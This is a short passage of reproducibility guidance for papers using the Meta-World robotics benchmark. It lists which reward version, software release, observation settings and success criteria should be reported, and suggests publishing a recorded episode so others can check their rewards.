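The current Meta-World release lets users choose the V1 or V2 reward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions*, results for task names ending in "-v1" or "-v2" use the matching reward. Current task names end in "-v3" with either reward, so readers can no longer tell from a name such as sweep-into-v3 which reward function was used.

A paper therefore needs to state:

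- the exact software version, rather than "the latest";
- the reward function that produced the labels, and the one used for any reported returns;
- whether the agent can see the target;
- which starting positions and targets vary between episodes, and what history the agent receives;
- whether success counts at any step or only at the end, and which tests the reported score includes.

For example, a paper might specify that it uses Sweep Into from Meta-World release 3.0.0, with V2 rewards for both labels and returns. The target is visible, the ball position is random, the arm position is fixed, and observations include no history. Success at any step counts as success, and the reported result is the average of the last ten tests.

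For scripted teachers, the paper should also give the share of ties and the share of labels that contradict the oracle, since both can change with the reward. Researchers could also publish one recorded episode with the reward at every step. Others could then replay the same actions from the same starting state and check whether their installation gives the same rewards.
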